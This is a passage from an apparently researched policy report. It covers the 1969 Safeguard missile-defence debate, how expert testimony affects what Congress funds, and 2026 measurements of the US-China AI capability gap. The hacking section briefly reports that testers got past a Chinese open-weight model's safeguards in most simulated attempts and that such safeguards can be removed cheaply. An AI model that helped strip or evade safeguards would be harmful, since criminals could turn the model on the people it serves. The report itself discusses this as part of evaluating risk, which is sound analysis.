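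False alarms can also make later estimates worse, as the low forecasts after the missile gap suggest. They can damage diplomacy too. Critics of the 1979 SALT II arms treaty cited the supposed vulnerability of American ICBMs in arguing against it, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

But a treaty can sometimes deal with a possible gap more cheaply than weapons can. In the late 1960s, American estimates of the number of Soviet missile-defence launchers ran as high as 7,000. The ABM Treaty and a later protocol limited each side to 100.

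## Does independent expert testimony change what legislators fund?

Independent experts can make legislators doubt a weapon, but their testimony has seldom determined how much money it gets. In 1969 scientists helped bring the Safeguard missile-defence system within one vote of defeat in the Senate, but Congress funded it. Congress closed the system six years later, after a treaty had removed much of its purpose and the Pentagon had admitted one of its main weaknesses.

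### What Safeguard was for

Safeguard was an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that used radar at each site to direct two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. According to Time's *An ABM Primer*, the long-range Spartan would meet incoming warheads above the atmosphere, and the smaller Sprint would intercept any that got through once they were within 40 miles of the target.

The system grew out of a warning of a gap. In November 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disclosed that the Soviet Union was deploying missile defences. Pentagon leaks described one set of defences around Moscow and a second, larger set that later turned out to be for use against aircraft. This account comes from *Advising or Legitimizing*, by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, who sympathize with the system's critics. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) says President Johnson feared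 that Republicans would accuse him of an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election.

In January 1967 President Johnson asked all past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether the country should build a defence against a Soviet missile attack. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) reports that they all said no. That September Johnson approved a smaller system, Sentinel, to stop the few missiles that China might one day have.

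Scientists who advised presidents in private helped to prevent any deployment of missile defence for ten years, against the army's wishes, until Johnson gave way. When the Senate added $167.9 million for missile defence in 1966, McNamara did not spend it. An expert who persuades the executive branch can therefore stop a weapon even if Congress funds it. After Johnson's decision, the scientists had to persuade Congress instead, which was harder.

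President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969, keeping most of the equipment. He planned up to twelve sites, starting with two that would protect Minuteman ICBMs in Montana and North Dakota. The full system would also defend the population against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. Spinardi found that some supporters inside the administration wanted only to protect American missiles, while others saw Safeguard as a first step towards a large defence of cities.

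The main threat they cited was the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM. The Soviet Union had a little over 200 of them, and John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said it could have 500 by 1975, with three warheads each. In that case "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American ICBMs might survive an attack, according to The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969). Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said flatly that the Soviets were seeking the ability to destroy so much of the American arsenal that the United States could not retaliate. A few months earlier, Pentagon intelligence experts had testified that the Soviets were not seeking that ability.

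Time reported that $759.1 million was at stake for FY1970, in a bill that authorized more than $20 billion. The administration expected the whole system to cost $6 to $7 billion.

### York's objections and the replies

Congressional committees had traditionally relied on government experts for advice about weapons. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee heard no opponents of the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. On 6 March 1969 outside scientists, many of them recent insiders, began testifying to several committees. All four former presidential science advisers opposed the system, as did Herbert York, a physicist who had been the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering.

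That June, York told a House appropriations subcommittee that he doubted the country needed Safeguard (*York Testifies on ABM*, 1969). The United States could also retaliate with submarines and bombers, and he found it incredible that these and the Minuteman missiles would all become vulnerable at once. He also argued that Safeguard could not protect the Minuteman missiles even if every part worked, because each site depended on a radar that was roughly ten times easier to destroy than a missile silo. The Soviets could use small warheads to destroy the radars or exhaust the interceptors, and then hit the silos with larger ones.

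York also doubted that the parts would work in a war. The system had to stand ready for years and then fire at exactly the right second, after only minutes of warning. It also had to be incapable of firing by mistake or without an order from the highest authority. These requirements conflicted, because safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised firing would make the system slower and less reliable. Tests could not show whether it would work in a war, because test crews knew when the missile was coming and whose decoys it carried.

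Finally, York expected Safeguard to speed up the arms race. Both sides would build more missiles, because Soviet planners would assume that the system worked and American planners would assume that it didn't.

Senator Edward Kennedy commissioned a study as an alternative to the Pentagon's advice. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, and the lawyer Abram Chayes edited the study, which concluded that deployment would reduce national security. Wiesner also accused Foster of raising his estimate of future SS-9s from 500 to 600 to win support.

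When Senator William Fulbright challenged Laird to name independent scientists who supported the system, Laird listed eight. A subcommittee of Fulbright's Foreign Relations Committee invited four, and three testified. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Eugene Wigner wanted Safeguard as a step towards a heavy defence of the population against Soviet attack, a goal Nixon had rejected. Gordon MacDonald, a member of Nixon's science advisory committee, would accept a very limited deployment if the government also developed a system better suited to protecting missiles. According to Primack and von Hippel, none of the three tried to rebut the technical objections.

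Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made a moral case for missile defence. He thought the government should try to keep Americans alive in a nuclear war and not rely only on the threat of killing Russians.

Albert Wohlstetter, who later showed that many American forecasts of Soviet missiles had been too low, argued that the danger to the Minuteman missiles was real. He calculated that about 5 per cent of the 1,000 missiles, or 50, would survive a Soviet first strike in 1975. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist at MIT, calculated that 25 per cent, or 250, would survive. Doty points out that the calculation needed only high-school mathematics. The results differed because the two men had made different assumptions about the warheads, their accuracy and the strength of the silos.

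Doty thought the dispute over how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack mattered less than whether Safeguard would change that number. Enough would survive without Safeguard if the Soviets had far fewer than 500 SS-9s, and the Soviets would overwhelm the system if they had far more. Supporters had concentrated on whether the missiles needed protection and critics on whether Safeguard could protect them, so a senator could accept much of what both sides said and still not know how to vote.

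The administration knew about the weakness. On 5 March 1969, nine days before Nixon announced Safeguard, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him that it could protect Minuteman only against "very limited attacks". A Pentagon review at the end of the year estimated that, with four sites, 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles might survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 warheads. An attack by 2,000 would overwhelm the sites, although they would still absorb 300 to 400 warheads. The Soviets could replace those warheads with 100 to 133 more SS-9s, each carrying three. One army analysis estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles.

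### The Senate votes

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by 10 votes to 7. According to a Canadian embassy message summarized in the University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*, Safeguard's opponents planned a minority report, and most commentators could not remember an earlier one against a major defence system.

The table lists the main Senate votes before, during and after the 1969 debate. Each amendment would have restricted the ABM programme.

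| Date | What the amendment would have done | For | Against | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Delay ABM spending until July 1969 | 34 | 52 | Voteview |
| 24 June 1968 | Cut $227.3 million for Sentinel | 12 | 72 | Voteview |
| 6 August 1969 | Bar all Safeguard money, including research | 11 | 89 | Voteview |
| 6 August 1969 | Bar all Safeguard money but allow research on other ABM systems | 50 | 50 | Voteview |
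| 6 August 1969 | Allow research but bar deployment | 49 | 51 | Voteview |
| 7 August 1969 | Let the programme continue but bar the purchase of operational missiles | 27 | 70 | Voteview |
| 15 December 1969 | Remove Safeguard from the appropriations bill | 36 | 49 | Voteview |
| 12 August 1970 | Remove money for the first two sites | 33 | 62 | Voteview |
| 12 August 1970 | Remove $322.2 million for more sites | 47 | 52 | Voteview |

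The tie resulted from tactics. Most opponents of Safeguard supported a plan by Senators John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart to pay for research but forbid deployment. Senator Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, would not vote any money for Safeguard, even for research. After her first amendment failed badly, the Cooper-Hart group persuaded her to offer a milder one, and they all voted for it. Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against it, making the count 50 to 51. Spinardi treats Agnew's vote as decisive, but a tied amendment fails anyway, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed out. The Cooper-Hart plan then lost by two votes.

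By 7 August, few senators supported a middle position. Senator Thomas McIntyre's compromise of that date would have let most of the work continue, and it attracted far fewer votes than the stricter proposals.

The August votes all concerned the authorization. When the Senate voted on the appropriation in December, support for removing Safeguard fell to 42 per cent of those voting. Fifteen senators did not vote, and part of the drop may reflect that opponents had already lost. Still, the tie on the authorization did not lead to a comparable challenge to the funding.

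### Did the testimony cause the near defeat?

Independent expert testimony probably does not change what legislators fund by itself. In the 1969 Senate debate over anti-ballistic missiles (ABM), much of the opposition already existed when the hearings began. On 10 March, four days after outside scientists first testified, Nixon's adviser Bryce Harlow estimated that even a modified ABM plan would lose by 58 votes to 42. By August the opposition had fallen to 50. If the testimony had been changing many minds, the opposition should have grown.

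These numbers come from people with something to gain. Harlow was arguing for an all-out effort by the president, and a low starting count made Nixon's success more impressive. The testimony may also have kept senators from giving in to Nixon, who lobbied many of them personally, and the totals would not show that effect.

The larger change came between June 1968, when 34 senators voted to delay the programme, and Harlow's count the following March. During those months, people living near the planned sites began to protest. The army had named ten areas for Sentinel, eight of them near major cities. *Stopping Sentinel*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, describes what followed in Seattle and Chicago.

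In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, read in his local newspaper that the army planned a missile base in the suburbs. He and his colleagues spent two weeks studying the system and then called the press. At a meeting in Westchester that December, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people opposed the site. When an army colonel refused, on security grounds, to say how far from Chicago the missiles could be, the scientists told reporters that anyone could work it out from the Spartan missile's published range of about 400 miles.

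Local opposition helps explain why Laird halted Sentinel in February 1969, but it explains the August tie less well. By then Nixon had moved the sites away from cities, yet half the Senate still voted against the system. After protests in Seattle, Senator Henry Jackson helped to get a site moved, but he still supported missile defence. The protests were also partly a result of expert influence, because the experts had informed and helped to organize them.

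The Vietnam War made senators less willing to trust the Pentagon and left less money for everything else. In *Safeguard and National Priorities* (Muskie, 1969), a speech given five days before the tied vote, Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine linked the ABM to both problems. A government committee expected the end of the war to free as much as $22 billion a year by FY1972, but had listed nearly $40 billion of desirable new domestic programmes. However, the war had been just as unpopular with many senators when they voted on other weapons, so it does not explain why the ABM came so close to defeat.

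Muskie also said that an "impressive array of scientific skepticism" had persuaded him. But he had expressed his doubts soon after Nixon's announcement in March, before most of the testimony. Senators of both parties probably used scientists to defend positions they already held. The White House did too. Kissinger sent Harlow a list of scientists who "probably favor the ABM" under a title that called their views unbiased.

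The best evidence that experts changed a legislator's mind concerns John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and supported the Safeguard anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. According to Doty, Stennis became convinced in 1970 that defending the population against China had serious shortcomings, and he led the effort to cut that part of the programme. He was not looking for reasons to oppose the whole system, and his change of mind affected the programme's funding. Doty had opposed the ABM himself, however, and may have overstated his own side's influence. The Pentagon was also unenthusiastic about the population defence, which would have made it easier for Stennis to cut.

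### How officials described the O'Neill committee

Senators often had to rely on officials for the views of the government's own experts. When asked in March 1969 which outside scientists he had consulted about the Safeguard missile defence system, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford. Panofsky, who thought deploying the system unwise, testified two days later that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour.

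The following year Foster told Fulbright that he had asked a committee of scientists, more of them against Safeguard than for it, to put politics aside and judge whether the equipment would work. He said the committee's report found that "this equipment will do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". The report was confidential, and the committee's chairman, Lawrence O'Neill, ran a research institute with ABM contracts.

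Two members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the Senate to object. Goldberger said the report had not supported the Pentagon's case for expansion, and Drell said Foster had credited the committee with recommendations it did not make. Both then testified against Safeguard. The Pentagon released the report in July 1970. The committee believed the government could design a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman than the proposed expansion, and its members had not agreed about the defence against China.

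Foster may have meant only that the equipment would meet its specifications. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, privately told the administration that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. Bell's doubts deserved particular attention because it had an interest in the contract. A senator who heard only that the equipment would "do the job" could not have inferred those doubts.

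The correction reached the Senate before it voted on 12 August 1970, but an amendment to block money for more sites still failed by 47 votes to 52. The administration did slightly better than in the previous year, when an amendment failed by 49 to 51. The two amendments differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that correcting Foster's description changed many votes.

### The operations researchers' verdict

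Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) to examine how the experts had behaved in the 1969 debate. Operations research, the use of mathematics to improve practical decisions, had become an important tool of military planning. In its September 1971 report, the society called testimony by the ABM's critics "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error", according to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971).

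The investigators found errors and biased assumptions in Rathjens's calculation of how many Minutemen would survive, and said Wohlstetter's was correct. They also rejected Wiesner's charge that Foster had changed his numbers, because the estimates of 500 and 600 missiles were for different years. Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg replied in a 26-page statement that much of the Pentagon information they had used was wrong or incomplete, and that the Pentagon's first estimates of the silos' strength had matched Rathjens's.

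Doty mainly complained that the society had examined whether Minuteman was vulnerable but mostly ignored whether Safeguard would help, where the critics had the stronger case. He also thought it applied two standards. It let Wohlstetter assume the Soviets could re-aim spare missiles within seconds to replace any that failed, although Wohlstetter did not claim that either country could do this yet. But when Panofsky called another Soviet tactic unrealistic, the investigators said he had to show that every reasonable version of it would fail.

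Five of the society's twelve council members objected to investigating individuals' conduct, and the journal printed some of the arguments in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). One member, Douglas Brooks, thought it disgraceful to attack people outside the profession over details that hardly affected the decision. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, replied that statisticians may criticize bad statistics no matter who produces them. The editor added that Rathjens had for years listed operations analysis as a specialty in a professional directory.

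The review did little to settle the dispute. Among the people Doty knew who understood the technical issues, all the opponents of the ABM criticized the report, and all but one of the ABM's supporters approved of it. Some readers with policy experience but no specialist knowledge thought the report made a strong case against the scientists. Legislators were in much the same position. Doty suggested that committees hire a small, balanced group of technical consultants to question witnesses, because other experts could see which disagreements mattered.

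### Why Congress closed Safeguard

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. The U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* records that the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. The treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The American site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, could no longer be the first part of a national system.

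On 2 October 1975, within days of the army declaring the Safeguard site fully operational, the House voted to deactivate it. The Senate agreed in November but let one of the radars keep running. Spinardi estimates that Safeguard had by then cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Pentagon witnesses had confirmed to the House Appropriations Committee that a Soviet attack could overwhelm the system. York had told one of the committee's subcommittees the same thing six years earlier.

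The scientists were right about an important weakness, but Congress acted on it only after the treaty had left the site with little purpose and the Pentagon no longer wanted to run it at full capacity for more than a year. The scientists may have helped bring about the treaty. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the negotiations, thought the 1969 fight showed Nixon that political support for missile defence would not last, which made him more willing to trade it away. If Garthoff is right, their testimony affected funding through the treaty, several years after the vote it was meant to influence.

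### The physicists' study of beam weapons

In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, published a study of the lasers and particle beams proposed for use against missiles under President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Its panel had access to secret information and included scientists from weapons laboratories. The panel concluded that the existing candidate weapons needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence, and that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to find out whether they could be effective.

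The budget barely reflected this. For FY1987, before the study appeared, Congress gave the Pentagon's part of the programme about $3.2 billion of the $4.8 billion requested. For FY1988, the first budget after the study, it gave about $3.6 billion of the $5.2 billion requested. Congress cut the request by about a third both times, and funding still rose. The mix of projects would be a fairer test of the study's influence than the total, because the panel had called for more research on beams. The panel had also not examined rocket interceptors, which the programme's managers were by then promoting for the first deployment.

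In later debates, some legislators treated scientific criticism as a reason for suspicion. In 2000, the Senate debated whether to require tests of missile defences against decoys and other countermeasures. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that one opponent of the requirement blamed talk of countermeasures on "wild accusations from some college professors". The professors had long opposed missile defence, partly because of their expertise, and this record made them easier to dismiss.

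### Congress's own experts

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to depend less on the executive branch for technical advice. A board with equal numbers from both parties supervised the office. In a 1984 paper for the office, Ash Carter, the future defence secretary, judged the prospect of a near-perfect missile defence too remote to be a basis for national policy. Congress nevertheless continued to increase the Strategic Defense Initiative's funding for several years.

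In 1995 a new Republican majority ended the Office of Technology Assessment's funding of about $22 million a year, and the office closed that September. Republicans wanted to show that Congress could cut its own costs. Critics also said the office's reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work, and some conservatives resented its scepticism about missile defence.

The closure is a poor natural experiment because too much else changed at the same time. The House had a new majority and had cut its committee staff by a third. Missile-defence spending later doubled, but only under a president who favoured it. CAISI now does some of the technical work on AI, including tests of Chinese models, but it works for the executive branch, not Congress.

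### Studies of witnesses and experiments on legislators

Memorable cases like Safeguard may give a misleading picture of ordinary hearings. Ban, Park and You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, collected data on more than 750,000 witnesses at about 74,000 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They found that different types of witness bring different amounts of analytical information, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. A correlation between testimony and later spending would be hard to interpret, because a chair who already wants to fund a programme can choose witnesses who will support it.

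Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. They randomly assigned legislators to receive emails with a story, expert information or only general information, and measured engagement, such as whether recipients followed links to more material. Stories and expert information both attracted more engagement than general information alone, and stories did about as well as expert information despite the technical subject.

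This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants legislators to pay attention to AI, but it is also worrying, because a vivid account of a rival racing ahead may get as much attention as a careful estimate of the gap. The study did not test whether legislators who followed the links voted differently, and state legislators do not decide the federal defence budget.

Getting more legislators to read a message could change only a few votes. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 legislators read a general message and 130 read one with expert information. If one in ten of the 30 extra readers changes their vote, the expert information has changed three votes. That would have been enough to stop Safeguard in August 1969, but it would not have changed most of the results in the table. Even after a successful vote on an authorization, legislators would still have to decide the appropriation.

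In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) measured legislators' votes. Before the New Mexico House voted on a spending proposal in 2008, they gave a random half of its 70 members survey results showing opinion in their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Because the survey covered what voters wanted rather than whether the proposal would work, the result is better evidence of the influence of public opinion than of experts.

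The closest evidence on whether expert findings change what governments do comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the letters are cheap, bring in money and have few organized opponents. Persuading Congress to cancel a missile-defence system, or to fund a new AI testing office from a fixed budget, is much harder.

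## How large is the AI gap with China, and who measures it?

Most direct tests in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese companies were also short of advanced chips. Outsiders know much less about what China's armed forces spend on AI or do with it. A warning that China is catching up in AI may be about models, chips or military AI, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

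### Testing the models

The main official comparisons come from CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models. It concentrates on Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In spring 2026, CAISI tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

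CAISI borrows its scoring method from school exams, where examiners estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

Chance that the model solves the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ – θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. The table applies that ratio to three invented tasks.

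| Task | DeepSeek V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99.8% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Hard | 5% | 43% |

The same difference in ability produces almost no difference in scores on easy tasks, and CAISI's results follow this pattern. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

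CAISI expresses the gap in months by drawing one trend line through the scores of the best American models and another through those of the best Chinese models, then measuring how far apart in time the lines are. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. But DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to a list in advance and included unpublished tasks that developers could not have trained their models on.

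Other groups get broadly similar answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It has also published an analysis of hacking ability, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a newer model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, was about level with an American model released six months earlier.

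| Chinese model | What the tests covered | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Overall ability | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |
| Leading models since 2023 | Overall ability | 7 on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |

These figures mostly describe models that the public can use. American companies also have models they hold back, and Chinese companies may too, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller.

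### Why the published gaps differ

Percentages can make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put the top Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the top American one, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October the research service Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap on the LiveBench benchmark had narrowed to 3 per cent, from 15 per cent earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Yet only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

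A month later, the best American model scored 65 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. That is a gap of 28 per cent. China is unlikely to have fallen so far back in a month. The two indexes use different tasks, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Anthropic had just released a stronger model.

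In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging every generation of models on the same benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era. Once the leading models get nearly everything right on a test, weaker models can catch up on it while remaining behind on harder work.

Even a lag in months depends on the choice of method, because capability jumps with each new release. If a new Chinese model falls between two American ones in capability, the lag looks longer when counted from the release of the weaker American model than from that of the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, as CAISI does.

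The gap in months can depend a good deal on how it is calculated. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models from any country were on average 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. But the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months, so a politician could quote either four months or seven.

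### The warning about hacking

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly warned that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in critical areas of national security, particularly hacking.

Their evidence included a test by the American company Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete hacking programs without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. Barry estimated a gap of six to seven months for the same Chinese model. Both figures differ from the old six-month assumption by about a month at most, well within the uncertainty of these methods.

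Results from the summer also point to a substantial American lead. CAISI and AISI tested whether Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It scored 32 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The committees' better argument is that GLM-5.3 is free to download. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attempts, and the committees say that anyone can remove them for a few thousand dollars. A hospital or bank has to defend itself against whatever tools criminals can get, so the existence of a better model in California does not make it safer.

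### Who does the measuring

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology and so has a reason to show China far behind. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, a NIST press release quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". Defence officials who want funding have a reason to show that China is close. Companies have a stake too, since Anthropic competes with Z.ai and the Chinese companies want to look level with the Americans.

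CAISI tried to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It used the settings Z.ai recommends, including a mathematics prompt without which the model's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. It also repeated some of Z.ai's tests and got matching results. When it tested the American models' abilities, however, it switched off their outer safety filters, so their scores show the models' best performance rather than what an ordinary customer gets. The best reason to trust CAISI is that AISI and Epoch AI, which do not answer to the Commerce Department, found lags of a similar size.

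CAISI's work has since become harder to follow. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, asked Lutnick about reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments. CAISI did publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. But in November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had been renamed CAISSI, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It also reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House.

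### Chips and computing power

The evidence on chips mainly shows that China has a shortage, but there is no reliable count of the chips Chinese companies have. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory are what hold China back, and that its other supposed advantages matter less. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips. Chinese-born researchers have also mostly stayed in America. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

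A count of the chips inside China would not include all the computing power Chinese companies use, because they have also rented it in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The United States tightened its rules on this in November 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it has less access to chips. It also reports a forecast that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

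Private investment is no better as a substitute for a count. Stanford put it at $285.9 billion for American AI, according to Caixin Global, but private investment leaves out the state funds and subsidized computing that the House committees say help Chinese developers survive heavy losses.

### Did China's military spend ten times as large a share on AI?

In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, the founder of the American company Scale AI, told a House hearing that China's military was spending "somewhere between one to two percent" of its budget on AI, while the Pentagon was spending between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers* quotes the claim without giving a source for either range.

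Wang's percentages differ tenfold, but the difference in money is much smaller because the Pentagon's budget is larger. It was then roughly $850 billion, while China's announced defence budget was about $225 billion. His percentages would put AI spending at $0.85 to $1.7 billion for the Pentagon and $2.25 to $4.5 billion for China, a ratio of less than three to one. The ratio would be larger if China spends more on defence than it announces, as most outside analysts believe.

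The American share also depends on what counts as AI. The narrow count of $1.8 billion for FY2024 is about 0.2 per cent of the Pentagon's budget and fits Wang's range. GovWin's much broader count comes to about 2.5 per cent, which is higher than Wang's highest figure for China. China publishes no total for military AI, so analysts have to infer one, for example from contract notices. If Wang compared a broad Chinese estimate with a narrow American one, the difference in definitions could explain most or all of the tenfold gap.

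Wang also had a commercial interest. His company, Scale, prepared and labelled the data that developers use to train AI, and the Pentagon was a customer. He told lawmakers that the military collected 22 terabytes of data a day and should store it centrally and have as much as possible labelled. This may have been good advice, but it would have created more of the work Scale did. In the same week Govini, another company that sells data analysis to the government, said in a report that China was outpacing the United States.

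Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was less alarmed. He told lawmakers that the United States had an advantage in military data, and that the data China collects by watching its own citizens has little military use. Censorship might even spoil that data for training AI.

Scale has since become involved in official testing. It built a chemistry benchmark with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The benchmark concerns AI help with dangerous chemistry and does not compare the two countries' AI capabilities.

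### AI in the armed forces

The gap in military use is the hardest to measure and probably matters most for a defence budget. CNAS, a Washington think tank, examined it in a 2026 report, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CNAS estimated that Chinese models were 3 to 12 months behind. It judged that they could already help with intelligence analysis and planning operations, but that the armed forces had not used them widely because of their energy use and slow responses.

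Part of the evidence for that judgement was a software-engineering benchmark on which leading Chinese models were 5 to 10 percentage points behind American ones. Skill at fixing programs is some guide to a model's general ability, but not to whether an army has connected the model to its sensors, trained officers to use it, or decided to trust it under fire. An armed force with the second-best model could easily make better use of it than a rival with the best model but badly organized data.

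### Is China racing to build superintelligence?

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* is a paper on the AI race by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. He and others argue that American actors did most to create the picture of China racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted policies that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem intent on racing to build superintelligence.

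The idea that someone can win the AI race for good also depends on several assumptions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of them from Ó hÉigeartaigh. The first is that AI can speed up AI research, and the second is that beyond some point the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. He considers it plausible that AI will reach such a point. Even a lead of a few months could then be decisive, which is why the size of the gap worries people who otherwise care little about benchmarks.

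It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Without such a threshold, a warning about the gap can justify more spending whatever the test results are.

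China has serious ambitions in AI. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country a world-leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to the House committees, the State Council, China's cabinet, has also ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has made human-level AI its main objective, according to a news report that Amadori and colleagues cite. But the government may want its companies' models used around the world to gain exports and influence, and Alibaba's objective is a company goal, not a state programme.

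China's progress is better evidence that it is a serious competitor. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking in 2025, and that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind. The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Several Chinese companies deny relying on it, and Bloomberg Intelligence credits growing expertise instead. If the committees are right, China could use distillation to keep its models close behind American ones without a crash programme, but would find it harder to overtake them that way.

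Beijing could have a secret programme, or start one later. A crash programme would be hard to hide completely, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and large data centres. The chip shortage suggests that such a programme would struggle, but it doesn't show whether China's leaders want one. Rendall and colleagues fear that an American rush could persuade them to join in.

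### Better tests than in 1960, and the same blind spot

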